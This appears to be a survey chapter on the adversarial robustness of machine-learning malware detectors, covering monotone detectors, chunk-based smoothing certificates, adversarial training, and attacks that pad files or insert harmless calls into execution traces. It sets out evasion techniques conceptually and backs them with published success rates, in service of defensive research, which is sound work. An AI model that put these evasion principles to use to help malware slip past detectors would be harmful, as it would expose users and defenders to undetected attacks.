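The same features can be much harder to defeat in one model than in another. Gimenez and colleagues trained several kinds of model on EMBER's statistical features, then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. Every file evaded a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a program by the most similar examples in its training data. For 81% of the files, none of the attacks evaded a random forest. On this view, robustness depends mainly on a detector's structure and training, and less on whether its features are causal or correlational.

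Some designers restrict the model so that certain changes to a program provably cannot alter how it is classified. Others train the model on modified malware and measure how many attacks still succeed.

### The monotone guarantee

A monotone detector has a malice score that can never fall when a feature value rises. Suppose that the attacker can only add content, and that added content can only raise feature values or leave them unchanged. Then for a malicious file z and any modified version z′,

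φ(z′) ≥ φ(z)

which means that every feature of z′ is at least as large as the same feature of z. Since the score f never falls when features rise,

f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z)) ≥ τ

The last step holds because the detector flagged the original file, which means that file's score was at least the threshold τ. The modified file's score is therefore also at least τ. The argument holds for any amount of added content, even if the attacker knows every weight in the model.

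The guarantee can cause false alarms, because no feature can lower a program's score in a monotone detector. In the toy presence model, ten benign tokens with negative weights lowered the malicious script's score from 4 to −1. A monotone version must give those tokens a weight of zero, so the score stays at 4. But suppose that a legitimate password manager contains the same four suspicious tokens and all ten benign ones. The original model scores it −1 and passes it, while the monotone version scores it 4 and raises a false alarm.

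Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector with different features. For example, the detector's own verdict can serve as a feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If the detector is robust, no permitted change turns a 1 into a 0, so this feature never decreases. (Their proof uses scores and assumes that permitted changes never lower them, which is stronger than their definition of robustness.) The converse means that monotone detectors are not inherently less accurate than other robust detectors, but it gives no method for finding suitable features.

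### Where the guarantee fails

The proof applies only if the model is monotone and additions cannot lower its features. Frequencies don't meet the second condition. The toy frequency model is monotone in the share of suspicious tokens, but neutral padding reduces that share and can therefore lower the score. Byte histograms have the same weakness. Input limits can also create this weakness, because content added near the start of a file may push the original content beyond the part that the detector reads.

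Removing content lowers feature values, and rewriting lowers some while raising others. If an attacker replaces three of the script's suspicious calls with zero-weight equivalents, the monotone presence model's score falls from 4 to −0.5.

These failures occur in practice. On EMBER features, which include histograms, Gimenez and colleagues found that an ordinary neural network still detected 82.0% of malicious files under all eight attacks, while a monotone one detected only 71.5%. The monotonicity constraint also made the network less accurate.

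### From spam filters to ERDALT

Evading detectors by adding benign content is older than neural malware detection. Lowd and Meek showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could evade filters by adding "good words" common in legitimate email (recounted in Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, *More Is Never Less*, 2026). In 2018, Íncer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner applied monotone classification to malware. Their detection rate fell by about 13%, which they accepted in exchange for security.

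*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that the 2018 detector caught 62% of newer malware in a test with more than 1.1 million programs. On a small, easy collection of PDF files, monotone detectors averaged 99% accuracy with a false positive rate below 2%. An ordinary network had a false positive rate of 0.07% on the same collection, so even there the monotonicity constraint may have multiplied false alarms.

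Another early design restricted a network that reads raw bytes to non-negative weights. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024), this defence fails if the network compares separate "benign" and "malicious" outputs. Added content can then raise the benign output faster than the malicious one.

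Gimenez and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by learning suitable features from examples of attacks. Their detector, ERDALT, has a linear layer followed by a monotone network. The linear layer combines the original features into new ones that known attacks cannot lower. For each attack in the training data, the researchers calculated the perturbation vector, which is the change it made to the features:

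δ = φ(T(z)) − φ(z)

Training pushes the linear layer W towards values for which Wδ ≥ 0 for every such vector. If an attacker replaces `read_secret` with `read_secret_ex` in the toy script, the sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotone network can safely use that sum as a new feature.

If Wδ ≥ 0 for each of several changes, the same is true of their sum, so the attacker gains nothing by combining them. The proof assumes, however, that there is a finite set of perturbation vectors and that training covers all of them. Histograms break this assumption. When someone appends M bytes with histogram g to a file of L bytes with histogram h, the change is

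δ = M/(L + M) × (g − h)

which depends on the original file and the amount of padding. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and do not claim a guarantee for it.

The training data contained 12,000 malicious files from 120 families and 12,000 benign files, and each defence was given 1,033 attack examples. The test malware came from 550 other families. The table shows results with EMBER features.

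| Detector | AUC | Malicious files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Network with monotone constraint only | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Network with linear layer only | 0.943 | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (both) | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, selected features | 0.938 | 100% |
| Random forest, selected features | 0.952 | 100% |

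ERDALT was more accurate than the ordinary network but less accurate than unprotected boosted trees. Most of the gain in robustness came from the linear layer, which can also drop fragile features. For the last two rows, the researchers kept only features that none of the example attacks had lowered. A random forest with those features beat ERDALT on both measures, although nothing in its structure is monotone. Boosted trees with adversarial training had an AUC of 0.976, and about 95% of attacks on them failed. Each test used only 200 files, so a difference of one percentage point is two files.

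With the 40 hand-picked features, an ordinary network resisted every attack in the test and had an AUC of 0.899. A monotone network also resisted every attack, but its AUC was 0.690. The monotone constraint provided a proof of robustness but made the detector much less accurate, and the choice of features had already stopped all the tested attacks without it.

### A cheaper monotone detector

Herzog and colleagues further reduced this drawback of monotone detectors with MalSets, an Android detector. Earlier monotone detectors used a fixed list of features chosen during training, but 85% of the distinct feature strings in the researchers' test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets can use new feature strings because its general text encoder turns any string into a list of numbers.

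A small network then converts each string's numbers into 200 values, and max pooling keeps the largest of each across the whole app. If S is the app's set of strings, o is the added set and r is the pooled result, then

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

MalConv also uses max pooling, but its later layers can count a strong response as evidence of benign software. MalSets removes this weakness by giving its final layer only non-negative weights. The network that processes individual strings does not need this constraint, because adding one string does not change the values of another.

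The researchers trained on apps from 2021 and tested on 30 months of later apps from Google Play. Every month, they added the correct labels of the 400 apps the detector was least certain about. Five attacks inserted up to 100 code fragments from benign apps into each malicious one. The researchers calculated how these fragments would change the features without rebuilding the apps. The table compares ordinary and monotone versions of four detectors. The evasion column gives the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge of the ordinary version.

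| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | Evasion, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 |
| Neural network, fixed feature list | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 |
| Max pooling over all strings (MalSets when monotone) | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 |

No attack evaded any of the monotone versions, as expected from the proof. The monotone constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by 20%, compared with 65% for the neural network with a fixed list. Even with the constraint, MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary network and boosted trees did without an attacker.

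Constraining only part of the detector gave no protection. A detector with max pooling and an ordinary final layer remained almost completely open to attack. The neural network with a fixed feature list and non-negative weights only in its output layer failed every time, because additions could still lower the values that reached that layer.

New feature names help because, if a benign app contains all of a malicious app's features, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high. This problem affected 32% of the malware with the fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% with all the strings. A richer description gives the detector more ways to tell the two apart, but to score the malware higher it still needs a feature that the malware has and the benign app lacks.

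Herzog and colleagues left removals and obfuscation out of their attacks. MalSets also has no protection against a shortcut that counts as evidence of malice. If it learned that packing is suspicious, it would flag packed benign apps, and an attacker could lower a malicious app's score by leaving it unpacked.

### Voting over chunks of a file

Smoothing limits the influence of any small part of the input. In randomized smoothing, the detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes the majority verdict. The size of the majority can yield a certificate, a proof that no change within a certain limit will alter the verdict. Gibert and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes for one earlier method that deletes random bytes, but an attacker can easily add thousands of bytes.

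One deterministic method divides a file into chunks of z bytes and classifies each chunk separately. It labels the file by majority vote and counts a tie as malicious. Before dividing the file, the detector pads each header and section to fill a whole number of chunks, so content inserted in one place adds chunks without changing how the rest of the file is divided.

An insertion of p bytes can affect at most

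Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. If n_m chunks vote malicious and n_b vote benign, the certificate for a malicious verdict requires

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ

for an insertion. Overwriting p existing bytes is worse, because it can turn malicious votes into benign ones and so change the margin by two votes per chunk. The condition is then n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

For example, a 100 KB file has 200 chunks of 512 bytes. If the detector classifies 150 as malicious and 50 as benign, the margin is 100 votes. The certificate then covers inserting up to 99 × 512 bytes (about 50 KB) of any content, or overwriting about 25 KB. Overwriting that much of a real program would usually break the program, but the calculation ignores this and covers the worst case.

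Gibert and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on 500 malicious Windows files no larger than 1 MB. Each attack optimised the added bytes against the detector's scores. The table shows the share of files detected by ordinary MalConv and by a version with 512-byte chunks. The last column shows the share that the certificate guaranteed would be detected despite any change of that size and type.

| Change | Ordinary MalConv | Chunk voting | Certified |
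|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes of padding and slack bytes | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten sections of benign content | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All types combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The network that deleted random bytes fell to 73.8% in the padding test, below ordinary MalConv. Chunk voting lowered accuracy only slightly on unmodified files, with 96.1% on the full test set compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv, although another network lost about 2.5 percentage points.

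The certificate covers fewer files as the insertion grows. On the full test set, it covered 94.9% of files for insertions equal to 10% of the file's size, 85.6% for 50% and 43.1% for 90%. It covered none at 100%, because an attacker who doubles a file's length can always add enough benign chunks to win the majority vote. The toy frequency model has the same limit, since a majority vote also depends on the proportion of suspicious chunks. Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection falls sharply once the added benign content is as large as the original file. Malware can grow by megabytes and still work, so the certificate covers only attackers who limit how much they add. Monotone detectors cover unlimited additions but no removals.

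*Towards Certified Malware Detection* applies smoothing to EMBER features instead of bytes. It divides the 2,381 features into groups of about 50 and creates 50 copies of each feature vector. In each copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds random noise to some of the remaining features. The majority verdict comes with a probabilistic guarantee that it will stay the same for any vector within a certain distance of the original. That distance may not correspond to a limited change in the file, because appended content can alter all 256 values of the byte histogram at once.

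The researchers added altered copies of malicious files to the training data but left the benign files unchanged. A model trained this way could learn to treat missing feature groups as a sign of malice, which would make the alterations a new shortcut.

### When adversarial training helps

Adversarial training puts modified malware with the correct label into the training data. In its standard form, it solves

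minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over x′ near x of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The inner step searches for the permitted change that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. The model has no guarantee against changes that the search missed. Tong and colleagues' retraining with conserved features fixed is one way of making the inner search more realistic.

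In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied when adversarial training works. Their framework, Rubik, varies the data, features, model type and training attack. They spent over six months training more than 1,000 Android detectors, which were linear classifiers, decision trees and deep neural networks. The features came either from Drebin, which has a very large number of rarely used features, or from RAMDA, a much shorter list of permissions, sensitive calls and similar properties.

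Adversarial training generally made deep networks more robust with little loss of accuracy, but it often made linear models perform much worse. One linear Drebin model's F1 score fell from 86.1% to 72.6% when training allowed up to 100 feature changes per app. Adversarial training was more effective with RAMDA's short feature list because there were fewer combinations to cover. Robustness therefore depended on the features as well as on the model and its training.

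The choice of training attack also mattered. When Bostani and colleagues trained a deep network with Drebin features against PK-Greedy, it reached 63.6% robustness against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, which uses less information about the detector. Training with JSMA, which changes feature vectors without regard to whether a working app could have them, gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid, so realistic examples were less useful here than unrealistic ones. With RAMDA features, however, training a deep network against EvadeDroid protected it well against both attacks.

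Training on unrealistic examples can greatly reduce a detector's ordinary performance. For a linear model with RAMDA features, they reduced the F1 score from 71.3% to about 52–55%, while examples from PK-Greedy left it at 70.9%. Unrealistic examples are much faster to generate, taking less than a tenth of a second per modified app, compared with more than 200 seconds for PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. Even with a shortcut that cut the longer time to about one second, a single pass through the training data could take 15 hours.

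Small adjustments to the training settings sometimes had large effects on robustness. One decision tree's robustness fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the number of changes permitted in training rose from 50 to 55, then recovered to 49.2% at 60. A good result at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a method works in general.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, a more recent study of Windows detectors that update themselves as malware changes, also found that protection depends on the attack. Adversarial training was essential against changes to feature vectors, but it barely helped against rewritten programs and severely reduced detection of ordinary malware. The detector already resisted the rewriting surprisingly well without adversarial training.

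Retraining on real attacks can nevertheless bring an ordinary detector closer to a provably robust one. When Herzog and colleagues included attacked apps in their monthly updates, evasion of the ordinary max-pooling detector fell from 96.5% to about 24.5%. Its F1 score under attack was 36.7, close to MalSets's 38.4. Without an attack, its score was almost ten points higher than MalSets's. If the attacker modified apps further to keep them out of the monthly labelling, the ordinary detector's score fell to 30.3. Which detector is better therefore depends on how much malware is modified in this way and how much the defender can learn from it.

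### A defence against rare feature values

*Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) traces part of the problem to sparsity. Many feature values occur in very few training files, so a model can give them extreme weights without making noticeably more errors in training. In the EMBER data, for example, files with more than 1,607 references to the Windows registry were very likely to pass as benign. An attacker can exploit this by adding content to a malicious file until it reaches such a value.

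The defence limits extreme values, merges neighbouring ranges until each contains at least 8% of the training files, and combines rare values of different features. During training, it also replaces some of each file's feature values with rare ones, without changing the label. This makes the network less likely to rely on any rare value. The F1 score on EMBER rose from 99.30% to 99.49%, so the defence did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

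On its own, it gave only marginal protection against evasion. An attack that inserted benign content succeeded more than 60% of the time against every model tested. Tian and colleagues then added PAD, an existing defence that combines adversarial training with a second network that checks for signs of modification. The table shows attack success rates.

| Detector | Benign content added | MAB-Malware |
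|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with PAD | 86.8% | 96.8% |
| Merged values with PAD | 56.3% | 87.3% |
| Merged values and rare-value training with PAD | 25.6% | 80.6% |

The combination worked far better than PAD alone against added content, but four out of five files still evaded it after MAB-Malware's wider range of changes. Removing the second network raised the attack success rate for added content from 25.6% to 68.5%. The full system also rejected about 3% of files as suspicious, and someone would have to decide what to do with them.

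Binary features protect PDF detectors less reliably than earlier results suggested. Tian and colleagues converted 135 PDFRate features to zeros and ones and trained a neural network on them. An attack that imitated a single benign PDF succeeded 23% of the time, but with 30 benign PDFs to imitate, it succeeded 93.5% of the time. Adding PAD to their own method reduced the success rate of the 30-PDF attack to 8.5%.

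### Adversarial training on live Python packages

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tested adversarial training on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Their detector uses boosted trees and static features, mostly counts. These include occurrences of 215 security-related calls, five suspicious sequences of call types, and signs of obfuscation (code written to hide its purpose). The call sequences describe possible behaviour, but the other features are largely statistical.

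The researchers rewrote strings and calls, renamed items and inserted useless code, choosing changes that lowered the detector's score. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of malicious packages fell from 95.27% to 24.30%. After adversarial training, the detection rate was 86.81% against new modifications optimised for the retrained detector. Detection of unmodified packages did not decline.

This is good evidence that training can make the same statistical features much more robust. But the training and test attacks used the same types of change, and the researchers designed 12 of the features to count traces of those changes. The detector may have learned to recognise the rewriting itself, so it could wrongly flag legitimate packages that encode their strings.

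Results on newly published packages were more modest. The researchers first examined 122,398 releases from 80 days in 2024, then 91,949 releases from 37 days in 2025. The table shows how many malicious packages were caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test period | Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 354 malicious packages | Benchmark | 242 | 246 |
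| 2025, 216 malicious packages | Benchmark | 147 | 153 |
| 2025, 216 malicious packages | Benchmark and 2024 packages | 167 | 180 |

In the 2024 test, the researchers tried ten different amounts of adversarial data. Only one, 20% of the modified packages, beat ordinary training, and using all of them reduced the number of packages caught to 146. The researchers chose the best amount on the same data, so the four extra packages it caught are weak evidence of improvement. The 2025 results are more convincing because the researchers had already fixed the amount. Still, adding the 2024 packages to the training data helped more than adversarial training did.

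Changing the threshold lets the same detector serve different users. Repository maintainers have little time for false alarms, so the researchers set a 0.1% false positive rate for PyPI. The detector caught 92 of the 216 malicious packages from 2025 and raised 81 false alarms, about two a day. For a large software company, they set the threshold at a 10% false positive rate, which would have caught 196 of the 216 PyPI packages. At this threshold, the detector raised 46 false alarms among 1,596 releases that the company used, or just over one a day. None of those releases was malicious, so the trial could not measure detection.

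### Whether necessary features return through the model

Someone who favours features the attack needs can reply that monotone design depends on the same idea, because its proof works only if the attacker cannot lower the features that make a file look malicious. Gimenez and colleagues' results support this reply, since the monotone constraint failed on EMBER's original features, while careful feature selection stopped every attack even without the constraint. Rubik also supports it, finding that adversarial training tended to help when it altered the same features as the later attack.

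But a monotone detector requires less of its features than this reply suggests. They need not contribute to the harm, and they need not stay the same in every working version of the program, because the attacker may be free to raise them. The 40 hand-picked features include the number of sections and the number of imported functions, which are statistical. An attacker without the source code finds these hard to reduce, but a legitimate program can also have many sections and imported functions. The detector's structure matters too. Herzog and colleagues' ordinary and monotone max-pooling detectors used identical strings, but additions defeated the ordinary one almost every time and never defeated the monotone one.

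How much the two views differ depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can only add content to a finished program leaves all its original strings and calls in place, and a monotone detector can use any of them. If the attacker has the source code, they can remove or replace everything the attack does not need, so the only features they cannot lower are those present in every working version of the attack. In the toy script, a feature that records whether any call reads the credential meets this condition, but the presence of `read_secret` does not.

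## Whether an execution trace can be padded too

Much of the padding that defeats statistical features never runs, so it doesn't appear in an execution trace. The trace omits the 900 neutral tokens in the toy script's comment, and it would also omit an unused function or several megabytes appended to a compiled file. A program padded this way produces the same trace as the original, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

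But an attacker can also add operations that run but do no harm, such as checking the time or opening and closing a file. The sandbox records these calls along with the harmful ones. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018) judged that, of the 314 types of call a common sandbox monitors, all but two could be added to a program without affecting what it does. The type of a call is therefore rarely evidence of harm by itself.

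Both kinds of padding can change a static call graph. A call in a branch that the program never takes may still appear in the graph, but it is absent from the execution trace.

### Inserting calls into the toy trace

A shortened trace of the toy script has only two calls, `read_secret` followed by `send`. In one experiment, the attacker makes the script call `get_time` eight times between them. In a separate experiment, the attacker only replaces `read_secret` with the equivalent `read_secret_ex`. The table shows how each change affects five features.

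| Feature | Original trace | Eight calls inserted | `read_secret` replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of `read_secret` | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Adjacent pair `read_secret`, `send` | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Both calls within a window of five | Yes | No | No |
| Ordered subsequence `read_secret`, then `send` | Present | Present | Absent |
| Stolen credential passes to `send` | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the detector recognises the new call |

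Each inserted call lowers the frequency, as it did when the attacker added tokens to the script. One call is enough to separate the adjacent pair. A window of w calls can no longer hold both calls in the pair once w − 1 others stand between them, so four insertions would have been enough to prevent a window of five from holding both.

An ordered subsequence requires only that one call comes somewhere after another, so inserting calls cannot remove it from the full trace. The data dependence also survives, because `send` still transmits the value that `read_secret` returned. Replacing the calls removes the named subsequence and can also hide the dependence.

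The subsequence still matches after other calls are inserted because it ignores almost everything else in the trace, but this also makes it weak evidence. A password manager that reads a credential and later checks for updates could produce the same two calls in the same order, as could the harmless version of the toy script that sends a greeting. The data dependence excludes both, but a legitimate program that logs in to a server also transmits a stored credential, so even this feature needs context, such as the destination.

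The verdict may also change even if the feature survives. Suppose a graph model assigns a suspicion value of 1 to `read_secret` and `send` and 0 to every other call, then averages over the whole graph. The eight insertions reduce the average from 1 to 0.2, although the edge between the two calls is intact. A model that only checks whether the edge exists would give the same verdict as before.

Input limits can remove even the last two features. If a detector reads only the first 2,500 calls of a trace and the program makes 2,500 harmless calls before it reads the credential, neither `read_secret` nor `send` is in the input.

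### Attacks on call-sequence models

Some detectors use only statistics from a trace. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) reproduced an earlier detector that counts calls and ignores their order. The detector's best version, which counts individual calls, had an F1 score of 0.87 with 2,500 calls per program. The toy arithmetic suggests that inserted calls would dilute these frequencies, but the paper leaves tests against malware that imitates benign frequencies to future work.

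Most published attacks target neural networks that read calls in order, but the idea predates these networks. *Tarallo* recounts how researchers in the early 2000s evaded simpler system-call monitors by adding calls that had no effect or replacing some calls with equivalents.

The table gives success rates for three later attacks that only insert calls. The first results column covers edited recordings of calls, and the second covers programs that the researchers modified.

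| Attack | Edited recordings | Modified programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 98% if the attacker sees the detector's score, 88% if only its verdict | – |
| Tan and colleagues | 67.5% and 59.3% on average, on two datasets | All of 80 small programs |
| *Tarallo*, detector known to the attacker | 97–99% | 57–99% of runs |
| *Tarallo*, detector unknown to the attacker | – | 47–63% of runs |

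The figures from Rosenberg and colleagues are the highest for an attacker who does not know the model's internals, but *Tarallo* points out that they cover only evasion by edited recordings. The detectors in that experiment examined the type of each call and ignored its arguments, the values that the program passes to it. A detector that checks arguments could notice some pointless calls, but according to Rosenberg and colleagues, such detectors are four to ten times slower.

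In *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of model on Linux and Android traces. Their attack added about one call for every five in the original. The 80 modified programs that evaded detection were published demonstrations of software flaws. The one they describe in detail makes only seven calls, so a perfect result on such programs is weak evidence that the attack would work on malware that makes thousands.

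Three defences made little difference to this attack. It succeeded 60.6% of the time against a model with adversarial training, 61.2% when the detector merged similar calls into groups, and 62.1% when a generative model first replaced each trace with a similar undisturbed one. These rates are close to the averages against unprotected models, but they cover only one type of network and one dataset.

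Random insertions test how well a detector tolerates noise. Random bytes never evaded MalConv, but in *Tarallo*, random calls evaded a sequence model for about 26% of recordings when additions were limited to 20% of the original length, and for 70–72% when the limit was 70%. This is probably because bytes appended to a file leave the original bytes in place, whereas a call inserted into a trace separates its neighbours and can push later calls out of the model's window. Optimised insertions evaded the model for at least 97% of recordings at the 20% limit.

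Some sequence detectors divide a trace into windows and label the whole program malicious if any window looks malicious. Like a monotone detector, this rule keeps benign windows from offsetting a suspicious one. Rosenberg and colleagues still evaded such detectors, because insertions can separate the contents of a suspicious window so that it no longer looks malicious.

### Attacks on call-graph detectors

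In the most extensive recent test, call graphs were no safer than sequences. *FCGHunter* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Android detectors based on static call graphs in 40 scenarios and evaded them at an average rate of 87.9%. An evasion counted as successful if it changed a static detector's verdict, so the successes may include apps that no longer work, as with the apps re-examined in *DroidBreaker*.

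One of their results shows how easily a weak attack can make a detector look robust. Against a detector that combined a call-graph feature set called MalScan with AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple classifiers, earlier attacks either succeeded less than 24% of the time or could not be applied, while FCGHunter succeeded every time. Bettaieb and colleagues found an attack success rate of zero for their static graphs, but they did not test them against an attack designed for graphs.

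Published attacks on data dependences are rarer. *Tarallo* cites a 2017 attack by Ming and colleagues that replaced behaviour with equivalents to evade detectors based on graphs of the dependences between system calls. This agrees with the toy trace, in which insertion left the dependence intact but replacement could hide it from the detector.

### Why a second run can undo an attack

Editing an execution trace is easier than writing a program that produces the edited trace. A program can make different calls from run to run, depending on free memory, network conditions and the order in which the operating system schedules parallel tasks. Other running programs can interfere, and some malware deliberately varies its behaviour or stays inactive for a time. An attacker who works out where to insert calls in one trace may therefore find that the next trace is different.

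For example, suppose a detector divides a trace into non-overlapping blocks of five calls and looks for `read_secret` and `send` in the same block. The attacker adds four harmless calls at the start of the script, so that `read_secret` is the fifth call and `send` is the sixth, which puts them in different blocks. But if the script makes one extra call early in the next run, perhaps because the system was busy, the two calls move to positions six and seven, and the detector finds them together in the second block.

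Such shifts matter most when an attack depends on exact positions. They would not restore the frequency of `read_secret` after heavy padding, and they do not affect the ordered subsequence, which the padding never hid.

*Tarallo* measured the difference between recordings and live runs by running modified programs five more times in a sandbox. The attack's success rate was 97–99% on recordings and 57–99% in the new runs. The 99% for new runs comes from only 73 runs, in the setting where the attacker could add the fewest calls and choose from the fewest types. In the widest setting, with 1,414 runs, the rate was 57%. The researchers attribute the decline to variation between runs, which is more likely to displace insertions when there are many of them.

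That explanation is plausible, but the settings differed in more than the variation between runs. The modified programs could use only calls that they already imported and that were safe to add, while the edited recordings had no such limit. The settings also covered different sets of programs. Comparing two versions of the attack gives better evidence. With additions limited to 20% of the original length and no restriction on the number of available call types, a version based on one recorded run succeeded in 56.9% of runs, and a version that took several recorded runs into account succeeded in 74.7%. The extra recordings would have added no information if the runs had been identical.

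A defender could use this variation by running each suspicious program several times and flagging it if any run looks malicious. If an attack evaded detection in 57% of runs and the runs were independent, it would evade three in a row 0.57³ = 18.5% of the time. But runs of the same program resemble each other, so the benefit would be smaller. Three runs would also take three times as much sandbox time and raise more false alarms.

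The test with an unknown detector is harder to interpret. This second detector did consider the arguments of calls, and modified programs still evaded it in 47–63% of runs. However, the researchers could not use its recommended false positive rate of 0.1%, because at that threshold it failed to recognise the original malware. They instead set it to flag between 10% and 32.5% of benign programs, which would be far too many for most users.

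### Extracting related calls from a padded trace

If insertions leave ordered subsequences intact, a detector can look for those subsequences and discard the rest. Tan and colleagues suggest this as a defense against their own attack, and some of them built such a detector, described in Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach Based on Critical Behavior Unit Learning*.

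Their detector looks for behaviour units, which are short groups of calls that serve one purpose. Opening, reading and closing a file is an example. To find them, the researchers take fragments of at least three calls from unmodified traces and keep the ones that best separate malicious programs from benign ones. They then compare a new trace with each unit by computing the longest common subsequence, the longest series of calls that occurs in both in the same order. For the unit

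`open`, `read`, `close`

and the padded trace

`open`, `get_time`, `read`, `get_time`, `close`

the longest common subsequence is the unit itself, and the two calls to `get_time` drop out. A neural network classifies the program from the remaining units and their context. Zhan and colleagues report that this was more robust than the defences they compared it with.

The method removes isolated calls more reliably than complete harmless actions. If a program opens, reads and closes an irrelevant file, those three calls form a complete unit, and the detector has no basis for discarding them. The attack by Tan and colleagues adds fragments that are common in benign traces, so it may well add complete units. Whether those units change the classification then depends, again, on how the network weighs its features.

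Zhan and colleagues also consider attackers who replace calls with functionally similar ones. Extracting subsequences doesn't directly solve this, because the replacement has a different name, so the researchers rely on the surrounding units to identify the program. Other designs group equivalent calls or simplify the graph before classification.

The choice of units also depends on the training data. The researchers select fragments that distinguish the two classes, whether or not removing them would stop the harm. If most of the malicious files happened to use the same installer, a fragment from that installer could qualify, and extraction would then preserve a shortcut.

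### Hardening a detector on edited reports

Another defence keeps all the recorded information and trains the detector on the changes an attacker could make. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) applied a method called AutoRobust to a neural network in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The network reads a sandbox report's summary, which lists files, registry keys (Windows settings), commands, services and other items in 13 categories, including the system functions the program looked up during the run.

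AutoRobust uses reinforcement learning to train a program, called an agent, to edit the reports of malicious programs. The agent learns by trial and error, earning a reward when the detector accepts an edited report as benign. It may add entries in any category. It may also replace names, such as that of a file the malware creates, but it must change every occurrence in the report the same way. It may not remove entries or replace system functions, because either change could stop the malware from working.

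The researchers then add the edited reports to the training data, labeled "malicious", and retrain the detector on them along with the original reports. This cycle repeats 15 times. Each round starts with a new agent, since agents from earlier rounds often fail against the retrained detector. For the final test, the researchers train another new agent and use reports that neither it nor the detector has seen.

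They edited reports instead of generating modified programs because each change to a program would have required a new 150-second sandbox run. They estimated that a full training session would have taken seven years on their equipment that way. With edited reports, it took about 45 hours.

The collection contained 8,600 benign programs and 17,600 malicious ones. An average report had about 1,000 entries, and the table shows the attack success rate with up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits per report.

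| Training | Up to 1,000 edits | Up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unmodified reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, using gradients | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The ordinary detector was very accurate but very easy to evade, often with as few as ten edits. Gradient-based training barely helped. It alters the detector's numerical input without checking whether a real report could produce it. AutoRobust stopped almost every attack without reducing accuracy. This is strong evidence that a detector can learn to ignore harmless additions to a sandbox report, at least when its training included similar additions.

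Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. If the agent earns 1 for evading the detector and 0 for failing, its average reward is its probability of success. They call a detector robust with probability p if the best possible agent, limited to the permitted edits, has an expected reward of

E[R*] = 1 − p

This is correct, but nobody knows whether a trained agent is the best possible one. If the trained agent's expected reward is E[R], then E[R] ≤ E[R*], and so

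p ≤ 1 − E[R]

The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better agent might find more evasions. Leaving aside chance variation in the test reports, a success rate of 1.6% means the detector is at most 98.4% robust.

The threat model (what the attacker can do) excludes removals, replacement of system functions and changes to the source code, all of which the malware's author could make. The researchers exclude them because they focus on attackers who modify a finished program, and because source code can be rewritten in unlimited ways. But these are the changes that threatened the ordered subsequence and the data dependence in the toy trace.

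The reports also list each entry only once and in no particular order. Repeating or moving a call therefore does not affect this detector, and the agent could not have tried to separate adjacent calls or shift a window. This may partly explain why AutoRobust did so much better than the adversarial training that Tan and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different detectors, data and attacks, so it is unclear how well AutoRobust would protect a detector that reads calls in order.

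The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour without a network connection. The researchers confirmed on a few real runs that their kinds of edit were feasible, but did not measure the success rate on modified programs. Variation between runs would probably make the attack harder, and a wider range of malware might make the defence less complete.

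Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also found that, after training, the detector relied less on file names and more on commands, while system functions remained important. In a version that identified malware families, system functions became the most important category. They were also the only category whose entries the agent was not allowed to replace. The detector had learned to rely on entries that the experiment kept fixed, but an attacker who can substitute equivalent functions could change them.

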